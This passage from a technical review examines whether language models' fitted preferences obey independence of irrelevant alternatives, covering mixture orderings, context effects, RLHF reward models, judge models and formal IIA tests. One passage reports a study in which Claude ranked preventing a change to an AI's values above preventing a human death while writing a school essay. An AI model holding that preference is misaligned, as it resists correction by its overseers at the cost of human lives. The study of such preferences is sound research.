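Here u(i,k) is item i's utility in ordering k, and α(k) is the probability that the model chooses at random instead of following the ordering. The fit allows up to five orderings and estimates a weight for each, which is how often the model uses it. The table gives the effective number of orderings, the exponential of the entropy of these weights. Two equally common orderings count as 2, and a rare ordering adds less than 1.

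| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Asterisks mark fits that converged poorly. Values near 5 are also uncertain, because they are close to the limit and because the method recovered five orderings less reliably than four in simulations.

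The orderings don't always look like competing values. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities in its main ordering but third in two others, which together carry 41% of the weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Fitting human answers to the Moral Machine task also took three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, but those answers came from many people.

The researchers then tested the mixture on pairs they had left out, using the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which takes the strength of preferences into account. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

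### How far the rejection reaches

Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, so Chawla and colleagues are wrong to list their utilities among those that assume identically distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues are also wrong that all random utility models obey strong transitivity. Unequal variances allow the model of Mazeika and colleagues to break it, as the example with x, y and z shows. The mixture is also a random utility model, and it is useful here only because it can break strong transitivity.

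The violations therefore count against the Bradley–Terry model and any other model that combines a single ordering with identically distributed noise. They don't by themselves refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Cycles too strong to be sampling error would refute it, because in that model the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Because fifty items make 19,600 triples, one example picked from them is weak evidence that cycles are common. The paper's table of controls reports violations of strong transitivity and of the product condition, but not the number of cycles beyond those expected by chance.

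A fairer comparison would test the mixture against a single ordering with unequal variances. The researchers compared it only with a Bradley–Terry model, with and without random choices, and both versions obey strong transitivity. Some of the mixture's advantage might disappear against a model that could give Denver a larger variance. The researchers acknowledge that they also can't separate several orderings from correlated noise.

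Eight of the 28 fits also need only one ordering. A single ordering of this kind can't violate strong transitivity, yet the main test rejected strong transitivity in nearly all cases, so the mixture doesn't explain all the violations. The rest may come from unequal variances, or from models that give nearly unanimous answers that form a cycle, which would violate the triangle condition and rule out every mixture. Checking for such cycles would require no new data.

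The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found may be compatible with all this. Cycles are most likely when options are close in appeal, and jokes or pedestrians differ much less in appeal than their 500 outcomes, which range from trivial gifts to global disasters. Also, their rate of less than 1% is for the largest models they tested.

### What a mixture predicts for longer menus

Where strong transitivity fails in the main test, IIA must fail too, though Chawla and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Strong transitivity follows from the product condition, so any triple that violates strong transitivity also violates the product condition. For at least some triples of jokes, cities, isotopes or people, the odds between two items must therefore change when the third is added to the menu. We can't tell from the pairwise choices how much the odds change or in which direction.

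A mixture of orderings can correctly predict choices from menus with duplicates that a single logit gets wrong, for the same reason that mixed logit can. Suppose a model ranks a far above both b and b's clone 60% of the time, and ranks both far above a the other 40%. It then chooses a from the full menu 60% of the time, as under full substitution. A single set of Bradley–Terry utilities fitted to the same pairs predicts 43%.

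The random choices can also change the odds between two outcomes, even if there is only one ordering. Suppose a is three times as strong as b, and the model chooses at random 40% of the time. When a and b are the only options, a gets 65% of the choices and b gets 35%. Now add an outcome that is almost worthless, and assume that random choices are spread evenly over the menu. The shares become 58% for a, 28% for b and 13% for the new outcome, so the odds of a over b rise from 1.86 to 2.06. A researcher could mistake this shift of 0.10 nats in the log-odds for a change in preference.

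A mixture of logits is a random utility model, so it can't violate regularity. With fixed weights and utilities, it therefore can't reproduce the gains that decoys gave to job candidates with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The mixture could produce an attraction effect if a decoy could make the language model use one of its orderings more often. The researcher would then need to know how the weights depend on the menu, which pairwise data can't show.

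### The same outcomes in a different writing task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task during which a model made a choice and kept the two options the same. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in various regions, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, made the choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and also with no task. The models could reason briefly before answering. Each model chose between the options in every pair 20 times in each context.

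The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with rank correlations averaging 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when the task was a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

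The sizes of the utilities changed more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Scale cancels in a ratio, so answering more randomly in one context would not by itself change the rate.

Still, 2.47 overstates the typical change. It compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ somewhat even if the true rate were constant. The average ratio between two contexts, for the median pair of outcomes, was 1.55. The more extreme figures, such as a factor of 38 for the top 5% of pairs, probably result largely from dividing by utilities close to zero. Paraphrasing and temperature had much less effect than context, but these controls come from a separate experiment on country rankings,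 so they don't show how much of the 1.55 is noise.

None of this violates IIA, because every menu has the same two outcomes. It resembles the case of the diner who learns something about the restaurant from seeing snails on the menu. The software logs that Mazeika and colleagues added had little effect, while two lines that made the choice part of writing a Reddit post had a substantial effect, so the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length. An extra option also adds text, which is usually more relevant to the choice than a software log.

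The context effects also complicate tests of IIA. If a researcher fits utilities to bare pairwise questions and then checks them on a longer menu inside a shopping task, a shift in the odds could come from the task rather than the extra options. Choices pooled from several contexts could also violate IIA even if the model satisfied it within each context, as the pooled choices did for the group that chose between ponies and bicycles.

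### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities predict anything besides choices. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four sets of outcomes. Three sets were about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth was about political policies. The utilities correctly predicted the choice in 94.4% of held-out pairs on average, and in at least 88.9% in every set. Some predictions were probably easy, since the outcomes that save lives also differ in how many they save.

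The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome.

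Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant gain. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons overall, with improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could therefore write better entries, and the judges could recognize them. Neither larger utility gaps nor letting the models reason before writing their essays made entries for preferred outcomes better.

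The choice of outcomes limits this result. In three of the four sets, even the bottom third consists of saved lives, so the models were mostly comparing one good cause with another. When Zhou and Ackerman attached a plainly harmful cause to winning, the harmful side won only 40.5% of comparisons against a version with no cause. So models do respond to some consequences, but the harmful causes were not part of the fitted rankings, and safety training may explain the response.

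This experiment doesn't test IIA either, because each prompt mentions only one outcome and gives the model no alternative to choose. Even if the fitted utilities don't predict which incentives lead the model to write better essays, they could still predict its choices from a menu of ten outcomes, since choosing from a longer list is much closer to the original pairwise task than writing a better essay is.

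The result does weaken one reason for expecting the utilities to predict choices from longer menus. If a model had stable desires that guided everything it did, both its pairwise choices and its choices from longer menus should reflect them. The utilities in this experiment predicted choices between new pairs very well but had no detectable effect on how hard the models worked. High accuracy on pairs is therefore not enough to establish such desires, and whether the utilities predict choices from a longer menu still has to be measured.

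## Rewards and values fitted from multi-option choices

Choices from longer menus contain information that pairwise choices don't, but the usual ways of fitting utilities to them assume IIA rather than test it. If a menu contains near-duplicates, that assumption can put the fitted utilities in the wrong order. This matters because developers train language models on scores fitted this way.

### From a choice or ranking to a likelihood

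Analysts usually fit a choice model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. In multinomial logit with a scale of 1, each choice of option i from menu S adds

u(i) − log(sum of exp(u(j)) over all j in S)

to the log-likelihood. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, write this out for any number of options in a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as immigration officers, although each of their prompts offers only two applicants.

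If all the choices come from a single menu, the fitted model reproduces the observed shares exactly, whatever caused them. IIA matters once the analyst combines several menus or uses the utilities to predict choices from a new one.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of Luce choices. The chooser picks a favourite, removes it, picks a favourite from what remains, and so on. If coffee, tea and milk have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is

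3/(3 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) × 1/1 = 1/3.

The first factor uses the same strengths as on any other menu. The second keeps the odds of tea over milk at 2 after coffee is removed, even though this customer has just put coffee first. Someone who puts coffee first may want a hot drink, which would make her more likely than usual to put tea above milk. The third factor is always 1, because only milk is left.

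### Near-duplicate answers in reward learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from raters' choices how to score answers, and the developer then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that the reward model's IIA assumption can lead the language model to produce answers that most people don't want.

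The red-bus problem can arise with words. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, a logit model gives "dog" half the choices against "cat", but only a third once the synonym "feline" is added as an option.

The main example has two kinds of answer. Sixty percent of raters prefer the first kind, 40% prefer the second, and all are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Every menu has two answers of the first kind and one of the second. The first two split their supporters and get 30% of choices each, while the third gets 40%. A logit model fitted to these choices therefore gives the third answer the highest reward, 0.29 nats above the others, although most raters would choose either of the others over it in a pairwise comparison.

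The result depends on what the raters report and how the analyst uses it. The table extends the example to other kinds of data, assuming that raters rank equally liked answers in random order.

| Raters report | Method | Strength of the less popular answer (others = 1) | Its reward relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between one answer of each kind | Bradley–Terry | 0.67 | −0.41 |
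| Favourite of three | Multinomial logit | 1.33 | +0.29 |
| Favourite of three | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry | 1.33 | +0.29 |
| Ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Ranking of three | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry | 0.67 | −0.41 |

Plackett–Luce gets the order right here but overestimates the gap. This is because its second step compares a popular answer with the unpopular one only among raters who put a popular answer first, and all of them prefer the popular kind.

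Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices might be more robust. In the table, this works for full rankings but not when raters name only a favourite. When a rater picks one of the two popular answers, the data don't record that she also prefers the other one to the unpopular answer.

### Why pairs hide the problem

Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data of this kind, the reward model gives a higher reward to whichever kind of answer raters choose more often than its share of the options would suggest, counting only menus that contain both kinds. In a mixed pair, each kind's share is half, so the kind that most raters prefer gets the higher reward. Xu and colleagues therefore consider the flaw mild in standard RLHF, which uses pairs.

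On menus of more than two answers, the popular kind can take up more than half the places. In the simulation, the original language model writes the answers that raters compare, and 80% of them are of the popular kind. On average, the popular kind fills 60% of the places on mixed menus of three, 66% on menus of four and 78% on menus of ten. Since 60% of raters like the popular kind, the two kinds get equal rewards on menus of three, and the less popular kind gets the higher reward on menus of four or more. A language model that already writes mostly popular answers therefore makes the problem worse.

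In the simulation, the tuned language model wrote almost only the less popular kind of text. Direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, had the same problem.

That outcome is partly due to how Xu and colleagues set up the tuning. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, but here the weight on the reward grows with the number of ratings, so the penalty eventually stops mattering. With a fixed penalty, the change could be much smaller. For example, if a model writes the popular kind of answer 80% of the time and the reward gap is 0.29 in the wrong direction, tuning lowers that share to 75% when the penalty and the reward have equal weight, and to 18% when the penalty has a tenth of the reward's weight.

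Two other training methods can fail even with pairs, because they treat the probability of writing an answer as its strength. Suppose there are ten ways to word the popular answer and 100 ways to word the other one. If the popular answer wins 60% of pairwise choices, these methods make each of its wordings 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other answer. Its total probability is then 15/(15 + 100), or 13%. With 1,000 wordings of the unpopular answer, it is 1.5%. Xu and colleagues infer that these methods favour long answers, which can be worded in more ways, but did not test this on real language models.

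### A test with two GPT models

Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered briefly, while GPT-4 added information. They used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, asking it to pick the best concise answer 30% of the time and the most informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it was choosing between one answer from each model or among one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

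The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher than GPT-3.5's, and its scores predicted about 70% of choices between new pairs. The model trained on menus of four tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy was below 50%.

Simple arithmetic predicts the reversal. With three answers sharing 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, which is less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The two extra answers lower GPT-4's reward by log 3, or 1.10 nats, which is more than its lead of 0.85 nats in pairs. If 80% of choices had gone to GPT-4, the order would have stayed correct, but the gap would still have shrunk from 1.39 to 0.29 nats. (The paper's own explanation has a slip. If a concise answer gets 2/5 of the choices against one informative answer, IIA implies 2/11 against three, not 2/3.)

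The published results cover one question, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for others. The menus were also designed to contain three near-duplicates. The experiment provides good evidence that the problem affects real reward models, but little evidence of how large it is in ordinary training data, where the answers on a menu may differ more.

### The voting condition again

Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize reward learning for violating IIA. They explain in an appendix that they mean the voting condition, whereas Xu and colleagues mean Luce's. The two criticisms are compatible because a reward model can satisfy Luce's condition and still violate the voting one.

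They tested the voting condition on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They simulated comparisons by the five voters from the earlier example, three of whom prefer blue to red. After RLHF on comparisons of only red and blue, the model almost always answered blue. When the comparisons also included green, it almost always answered red.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three pairs puts red 0.31 nats ahead of blue. It predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but only 40% of the voters prefer red. So pairwise data, which looked fairly safe in Xu and colleagues' analysis, can also produce the wrong order.

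Their duplicates were equally good, whereas green is an inferior copy of red that every voter ranks immediately below red. If voters were indifferent between red and green, blue would keep its lead. Because they all prefer red to green, adding green raises red's fitted score much as a decoy would, even though no voter has changed a choice.

The same could happen with a single language model if its choices come from several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues propose. Adding outcomes to a pairwise study could then change the order of the fitted utilities, even if the model's choices between the old outcomes stayed the same.

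Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a voting rule called a maximal lottery. It assigns each option a probability so that no other assignment would beat it in an average majority vote. An option that wins every pairwise vote gets a probability of 1. They trained a second copy of Gemma with a method that approximates this rule, and this copy almost always answered blue, with or without green. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it answered with each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF version settled on one.

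The rule is also unaffected by clones, but it produces a collective choice, not a measure of how strongly anyone prefers an option. A colour that wins every vote by 51 to 49 gets the same probability as one that wins unanimously.

### Judge models with a different third answer

Developers also use language models as judges to compare answers in place of people. In an appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a third answer affects how a judge orders the other two. They asked two Llama 3 models to rank answers A, B and C to a prompt, then A, B and D, and counted how often the order of A and B reversed. A and B were in the same positions in both lists shown to the models. A separate test counted cycles in pairwise comparisons.

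| Judge | Reversals, third answer last | Reversals, third answer first | Cycles in pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% | 7.6% |

Tripathi and colleagues interpret the reversals as violations of IIA. The reversals may be violations, but the appendix gives no reversal rate for repeated runs of the same prompt. A judge that randomly put A above B 94% of the time on both menus would satisfy IIA for this pair, yet it would reverse their order in about 11% of comparisons between the two menus. If the judges always gave the same answer to the same prompt, every reversal would be an effect of swapping C for D.

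The higher rate when the third answer comes first is somewhat better evidence. These models process text from left to right, so an earlier answer can affect how they represent A and B, while a later one can affect only the final comparison. However, their judgments of A and B may also be noisier when those answers come later. The count also leaves out any change in the odds that doesn't change the ranking, so it can't measure how large the IIA failures are.

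Scoring each answer in a separate prompt prevents other answers from affecting its score. It also made judgments more stable in the main experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, which rewrote a losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise judgments but only 9% of those based on separate scores. As with Kev-4B, however, separate scores don't solve the clone problem.

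### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Economists often convert fitted utilities into money by estimating willingness to pay, the price increase that would exactly offset the benefit of a feature. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for three language models acting as travel assistants. Each prompt described one of 240 pairs of hotel rooms, which differed in price and six other attributes, and the model had to choose one room for the user.

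They fitted a logit model in which a room's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes, plus a constant for the room labelled B. If β(k) is the coefficient of feature k and β(price) is the coefficient of price, then adding the feature and raising the price by m leaves utility unchanged when β(k) + β(price) × m = 0. Hence

willingness to pay for k = −β(k) / β(price).

The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but its results include it. For GPT-4o, access to the hotel club adds about 7.44 nats and each extra HK$100 subtracts about 0.55, so club access is worth about HK$1,350 a night. The last column of the next table comes from a 2015 study of hotel guests by Masiero and colleagues.

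| Feature, HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the scale. Gemini's price coefficient is about 11 times Llama's, so the same price difference changes Gemini's fitted log-odds about 11 times as much, but this alone doesn't affect the comparison in dollars. The models answered at a temperature of 0, so very little of the noise in the fitted logit is randomness in their answers. It is mostly variation in their choices that the weighted sum doesn't explain.

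The estimates are still imprecise. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in every prompt, Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. They left out several smaller models, some of which always chose the first room or appeared to prefer higher prices.

### When a menu effect cancels

Every prompt lists two rooms, so the study can't show whether adding a third would change these values. The formula is still useful for working out which changes would matter. The next table applies some hypothetical effects of a longer menu to GPT-4o's coefficients.

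| Effect of the longer menu | Club access, nats | HK$100 on the price, nats | Value of club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.44 | −0.55 | HK$1,350 |
| Halves every coefficient | 3.72 | −0.28 | HK$1,350 |
| Adds 1 nat to the first room listed | 7.44 | −0.55 | HK$1,350 |
| Halves only the price coefficient | 7.44 | −0.28 | HK$2,700 |
| Adds 1 nat to rooms with club access | 8.44 | −0.55 | HK$1,530 |
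| Adds a clone of every room with club access | 6.75 | −0.55 | HK$1,220 |

If the longer menu only makes choices more random, every coefficient shrinks by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. A bonus for the first room doesn't change the ratio either, if the fit includes a constant for each position and the analyst assigns rooms to positions at random.

The value changes if the longer menu affects one coefficient more than another. For example, a very expensive third room might make the price difference between the other two look small. In the clone example, the two copies split the choices between them, so each looks less attractive by log 2 (0.69 nats), and the logit attributes this to club access. The same mechanism lowered the reward of GPT-4's answers.

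An attraction effect would probably not cancel out. The room that benefits from a decoy must be at least as good as the decoy on every attribute, so cheap rooms and rooms with more features benefit more often. The logit would attribute part of the effect to price and features, in proportions that depend on which decoys the analyst used.

Other changes to the prompt affected the coefficients unequally. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the club's description cut the average value of club access almost by half in all three models. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A third room would also add text about particular features, so its effect might not cancel.

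The ratio is especially unstable when price has little effect on the choice. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. When Reusens and colleagues also added three examples in which the traveller chose the more expensive room, Gemini's price coefficient became positive, so the ratio no longer gave a meaningful estimate.

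## Testing whether a fitted utility holds on new menus

Economists have had formal tests of IIA since the 1970s, but they usually had to use whatever menus people happened to face. A researcher studying a language model can choose the menus, which allows a more direct test.

### The Hausman–McFadden test

Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed the test that economists use most, and *Econometrica* published it in 1984. The analyst fits a logit model to all the choices from the full menu. She then deletes an option, drops everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two fits should give the same coefficients apart from sampling error. For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

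T = (reduced estimate − full estimate)² / (variance of reduced estimate − variance of full estimate).

The formula subtracts the variances because the two fits share data and the full fit, which uses more of it, is more precise. With several coefficients, the formula uses matrices. If IIA holds, T follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, and a large value is evidence against IIA.

Their example covers 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or neither. Dropping the households without a dryer nearly tripled the coefficient on running costs, from −0.013 to −0.036, but left the coefficient on the purchase cost at −0.016. The test statistic T was 20.9. If IIA held, T would exceed 16.8 only 1% of the time with six coefficients. The ratio of the two cost coefficients shows how heavily households discount future running costs. The implied discount rate fell from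 about 120% a year to about 40%, so the failure of IIA affected the quantity economists cared about.

Hausman and McFadden also fitted a nested logit with the two dryers in one nest and estimated λ at 0.36, well below the 1 that would give plain logit. But when they deliberately put the gas dryer in a nest with "no dryer", λ was 0.41 and the evidence against plain logit looked even stronger. Rejecting logit therefore doesn't show which model should replace it. They also warn that a high T can come from badly chosen explanatory variables instead of a failure of IIA.

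The test has a poor record. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found 276 studies that had used it, and 16.2% of the test statistics they reported were negative, which is impossible for a chi-square variable. They occur because the usual calculation estimates the two variances in inconsistent ways, so their difference can have the wrong sign. Most researchers have treated a negative value as support for IIA. Vijverberg shows that positive values are unreliable too, even with 100,000 observations, and recommends a corrected variance that Hausman and McFadden had mentioned only in passing.

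The analyst also has to decide which option to delete. In *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, Fok and Paap (2019) point out that trying several deletions makes the rate of false alarms hard to control. They propose tests that compare all pairs of options at once, and one of these had accurate false-alarm rates in their simulations.

A more basic problem with using this test on language models is that it includes no choices from a shorter menu. Everyone in the dryer study could choose "no dryer", and the data for the reduced menu were just the choices left after dropping that option. Suppose a language model answers the same three-option question 600 times, picking A 288 times, B 300 times and C 12 times. The odds of A over B are 288 to 300 with or without the 12 C answers, so the two fits agree exactly, even if the model would choose A far more often from a menu of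 just A and B. The test can work only if the options' attributes vary across prompts, and even then it can miss a change that the third option causes. A researcher should therefore offer the model the shorter menu as well. The two sets of answers are then independent, so the variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances.

### How much data a general test needs

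Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, asked how many choices any test would need to detect every violation of IIA above a given size. They define the size of a violation, δ, as the largest difference, over all events, between an event's true probability and its probability under the closest model that satisfies IIA. With an adjustment for how the menus overlap, the number of choices must grow at least as fast as √d/δ², where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus tested.

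For all pairs of n options, the bound is proportional to n/δ², so doubling the number of options doubles it. For all possible menus, the bound grows exponentially. Going from 10 to 20 options multiplies it by about 23, and going from 20 to 40 multiplies it by about 860. These are lower bounds, and Seshadri and Ugander don't offer a test that achieves them.

Testing is difficult because violations can leave the fitted utilities unchanged. Suppose a chooser prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each 60% of the time. Every option wins as often as it loses, so a logit model gives all three the same utility. Seshadri and Ugander's proof uses patterns like this across many menus, raising the choice probabilities of some options on one menu and lowering them on another so that the totals balance. A general test has to detect all of these patterns, and their number grows very quickly.

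A researcher needs much less data if she specifies in advance which violation she is testing for. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 60% of the time, and she wants to test whether adding an option that it never picks shifts the log-odds of that choice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, she needs about 260 answers from each menu if the shift is 0.5 nats, and about 6,500 if it is 0.1 nats. Luce worked out in 1959 that a comparison of this kind might take thousands of choices. If she can read the answer probabilities directly, the researcher avoids this sampling noise.

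### Measuring the size of a violation

With enough calls, almost any chooser will fail a test of exact IIA, so the size of the violation is more useful than a pass or fail result. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri et al., 2025) estimated this size for people's similarity judgments. Participants saw a picture of a target food and picked the most similar of three or four others.

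The statistical model scores each food's similarity to the target and turns the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. The scores have standard deviation σ. When the menu changes, the model adds a random disturbance with standard deviation σₚ to each score. Under IIA, σₚ would be zero. The ratio σₚ/σ compares the effect of the menu with the usual differences between the foods' scores, much as dividing by the scale did in the portfolio study.

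Corrêa and colleagues ran two surveys with the same 100 foods. In the first, they wrote pairs of questions designed to provoke context effects. For example, more people chose a kiwi when the menu also had a raspberry and a strawberry, but more chose the raspberry when a pear replaced the strawberry. In the second, they drew targets and options at random, then removed one option at a time from each four-option question.

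| | Designed questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores, σ | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Disturbance from the menu, σₚ | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Reported ratio | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Bayesian p-value for IIA | 0.041 | 0.0056 |

IIA failed about as badly on random menus as on menus designed to break it. For the random questions, a disturbance of 0.21 in each score corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.30 nats in the log-odds between two foods when a third is removed. That is within the 0.2 to 0.5 nats found for Jev, though the tasks are quite different.

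An estimate of σₚ can't be negative, so it comes out above zero even when IIA holds. Corrêa and colleagues checked this with simulated data that satisfied IIA and got 0.049, well below either survey's value.

They also tested whether the violations could come from pooling people with different tastes. After removing one outlier, they found no sign of this (p = 0.27). However, the test detects individuals whose answers are unusually surprising given everyone else's. If half the participants always matched foods by colour and the other half by shape, nobody's answers would stand out. I therefore consider the possibility of mixed tastes less settled than they do.

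### Letting the menu change the utilities

If the odds do depend on the menu, one can give every option a separate utility on every menu. That fits any data and predicts nothing about new menus. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a compromise, the context-dependent model (CDM). They split an option's utility on a menu into a part of its own, a part for each other option present, a part for each pair of other options, and so on. The CDM keeps only the first two kinds of part and combines them into one number, u(x, z), for the effect of z's presence on x. The choice probabilities are

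The probability of choosing x from menu S is P(x, S) = exp(sum of u(x, z) over all other z in S) / (sum over all y in S of exp(sum of u(y, z) over all other z in S)).

There are n(n − 1) such numbers. Adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, which leaves n(n − 1) − 1 to estimate.

| Options | Logit | CDM | Separate utilities on every menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 49 |
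| 10 | 9 | 89 | 4,097 |
| 20 | 19 | 379 | 9,437,185 |

Consider the earlier example of an attraction effect, in which A and B split evenly until a decoy, X, changes the shares to 42%, 56% and 2%. The CDM can produce it with these values:

- u(A, B) = u(B, A) = u(A, X) = 0
- u(B, X) = 0.29
- u(X, A) = −0.50
- u(X, B) = −2.54

On the pair, A and B both have a total of 0, so each gets 50%. On the menu of three, the totals are 0 for A, 0.29 for B and −3.04 for X, which give shares of 42%, 56% and 2%. Nested and mixed logit are random utility models, so they can't raise B's share when X is added. The CDM is not a random utility model, as *Choosing to Rank* (2018) points out, despite its full name, the "context dependent random utility model".

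With three options, the CDM has as many free parameters as there are independent choice probabilities in the data, so it can fit any pattern of choices among them. A good fit to one pair and its decoy is therefore no evidence for the model. Seshadri and colleagues prove that no amount of data from menus of a single size, such as pairs, can determine the parameters, but that data from every pair and every triple can if there are at least four options.

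Logit is a special case of the CDM, so an analyst can test IIA by checking how much the CDM's extra parameters improve the fit. If IIA holds, twice the gain in log-likelihood should follow a chi-square distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom for n options. In simulations with six options, this test gave false alarms slightly less than 5% of the time, close to the intended rate. A similar test, which compared logit with a model that fits separate utilities to every menu, gave far too many false alarms.

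Seshadri and colleagues applied the CDM to two surveys of travel choices around San Francisco, one of 5,029 commuting trips and one of 3,157 shopping trips. They rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷), and the CDM predicted held-out choices better than logit or mixed logit. As with the supermarket wines, nobody assigned these menus at random, so the result could partly reflect differences in taste.

The drawback of the CDM is that an option no longer has one utility that holds on every menu. In the example, B's lead over A is 0 nats on the pair and 0.29 with X present, and neither figure is more correct. For the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues studied, the CDM would replace 499 utilities with 249,499 numbers. A compact version describes each option by two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them. With two numbers in each list, 500 outcomes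 need 2,000 numbers. The compact versions also predicted the held-out trips better than the full CDM.

The assumption that effects add up can fail badly on long menus. In the example of the car and the blue bus, if each bus has an effect of −0.69 nats on every other bus and all other effects are zero, the car correctly keeps its 50% share when there are two buses. With ten buses, each bus gets nine of these penalties, and the car's predicted share rises to 98%, compared with 9% under plain logit.

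### A worked test for a language model

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a language model's utilities for good causes predict its choices from menus of three options. One set of options starts with two outcomes, "A library gets 1,000 new books" and "A park gets 50 new trees". She adds a clone ("Fifty trees are planted in a park"), a decoy ("A park gets 40 new trees") and an unrelated outcome ("A café buys new napkins").

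She asks about each pair 300 times in each of its two orders and each triple 100 times in each of its six orders, for 600 answers per menu. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the model has no position bias and never picks the decoy or the napkins. If the model did have position bias, she would add a constant for each place in the list and estimate these constants separately for pairs and triples, because a longer list may change the bias.

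The model picks books 60% of the time against either trees or the clone, which is a rewording of the trees option. It picks trees and the clone equally often when they are paired with each other. Logit utilities fitted to these pairs put books 0.41 nats above either wording of trees.

| Menu | Books, predicted by logit | Books | Trees | Clone | Shift towards books, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
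| Books and trees | 60% | 60% | 40% | – | – |
| With the clone | 43% | 56% | 22% | 22% | +0.53 |
| With the decoy | 60% | 48% | 52% | – | −0.49 |
| With the napkins | 60% | 59% | 41% | – | −0.04 |

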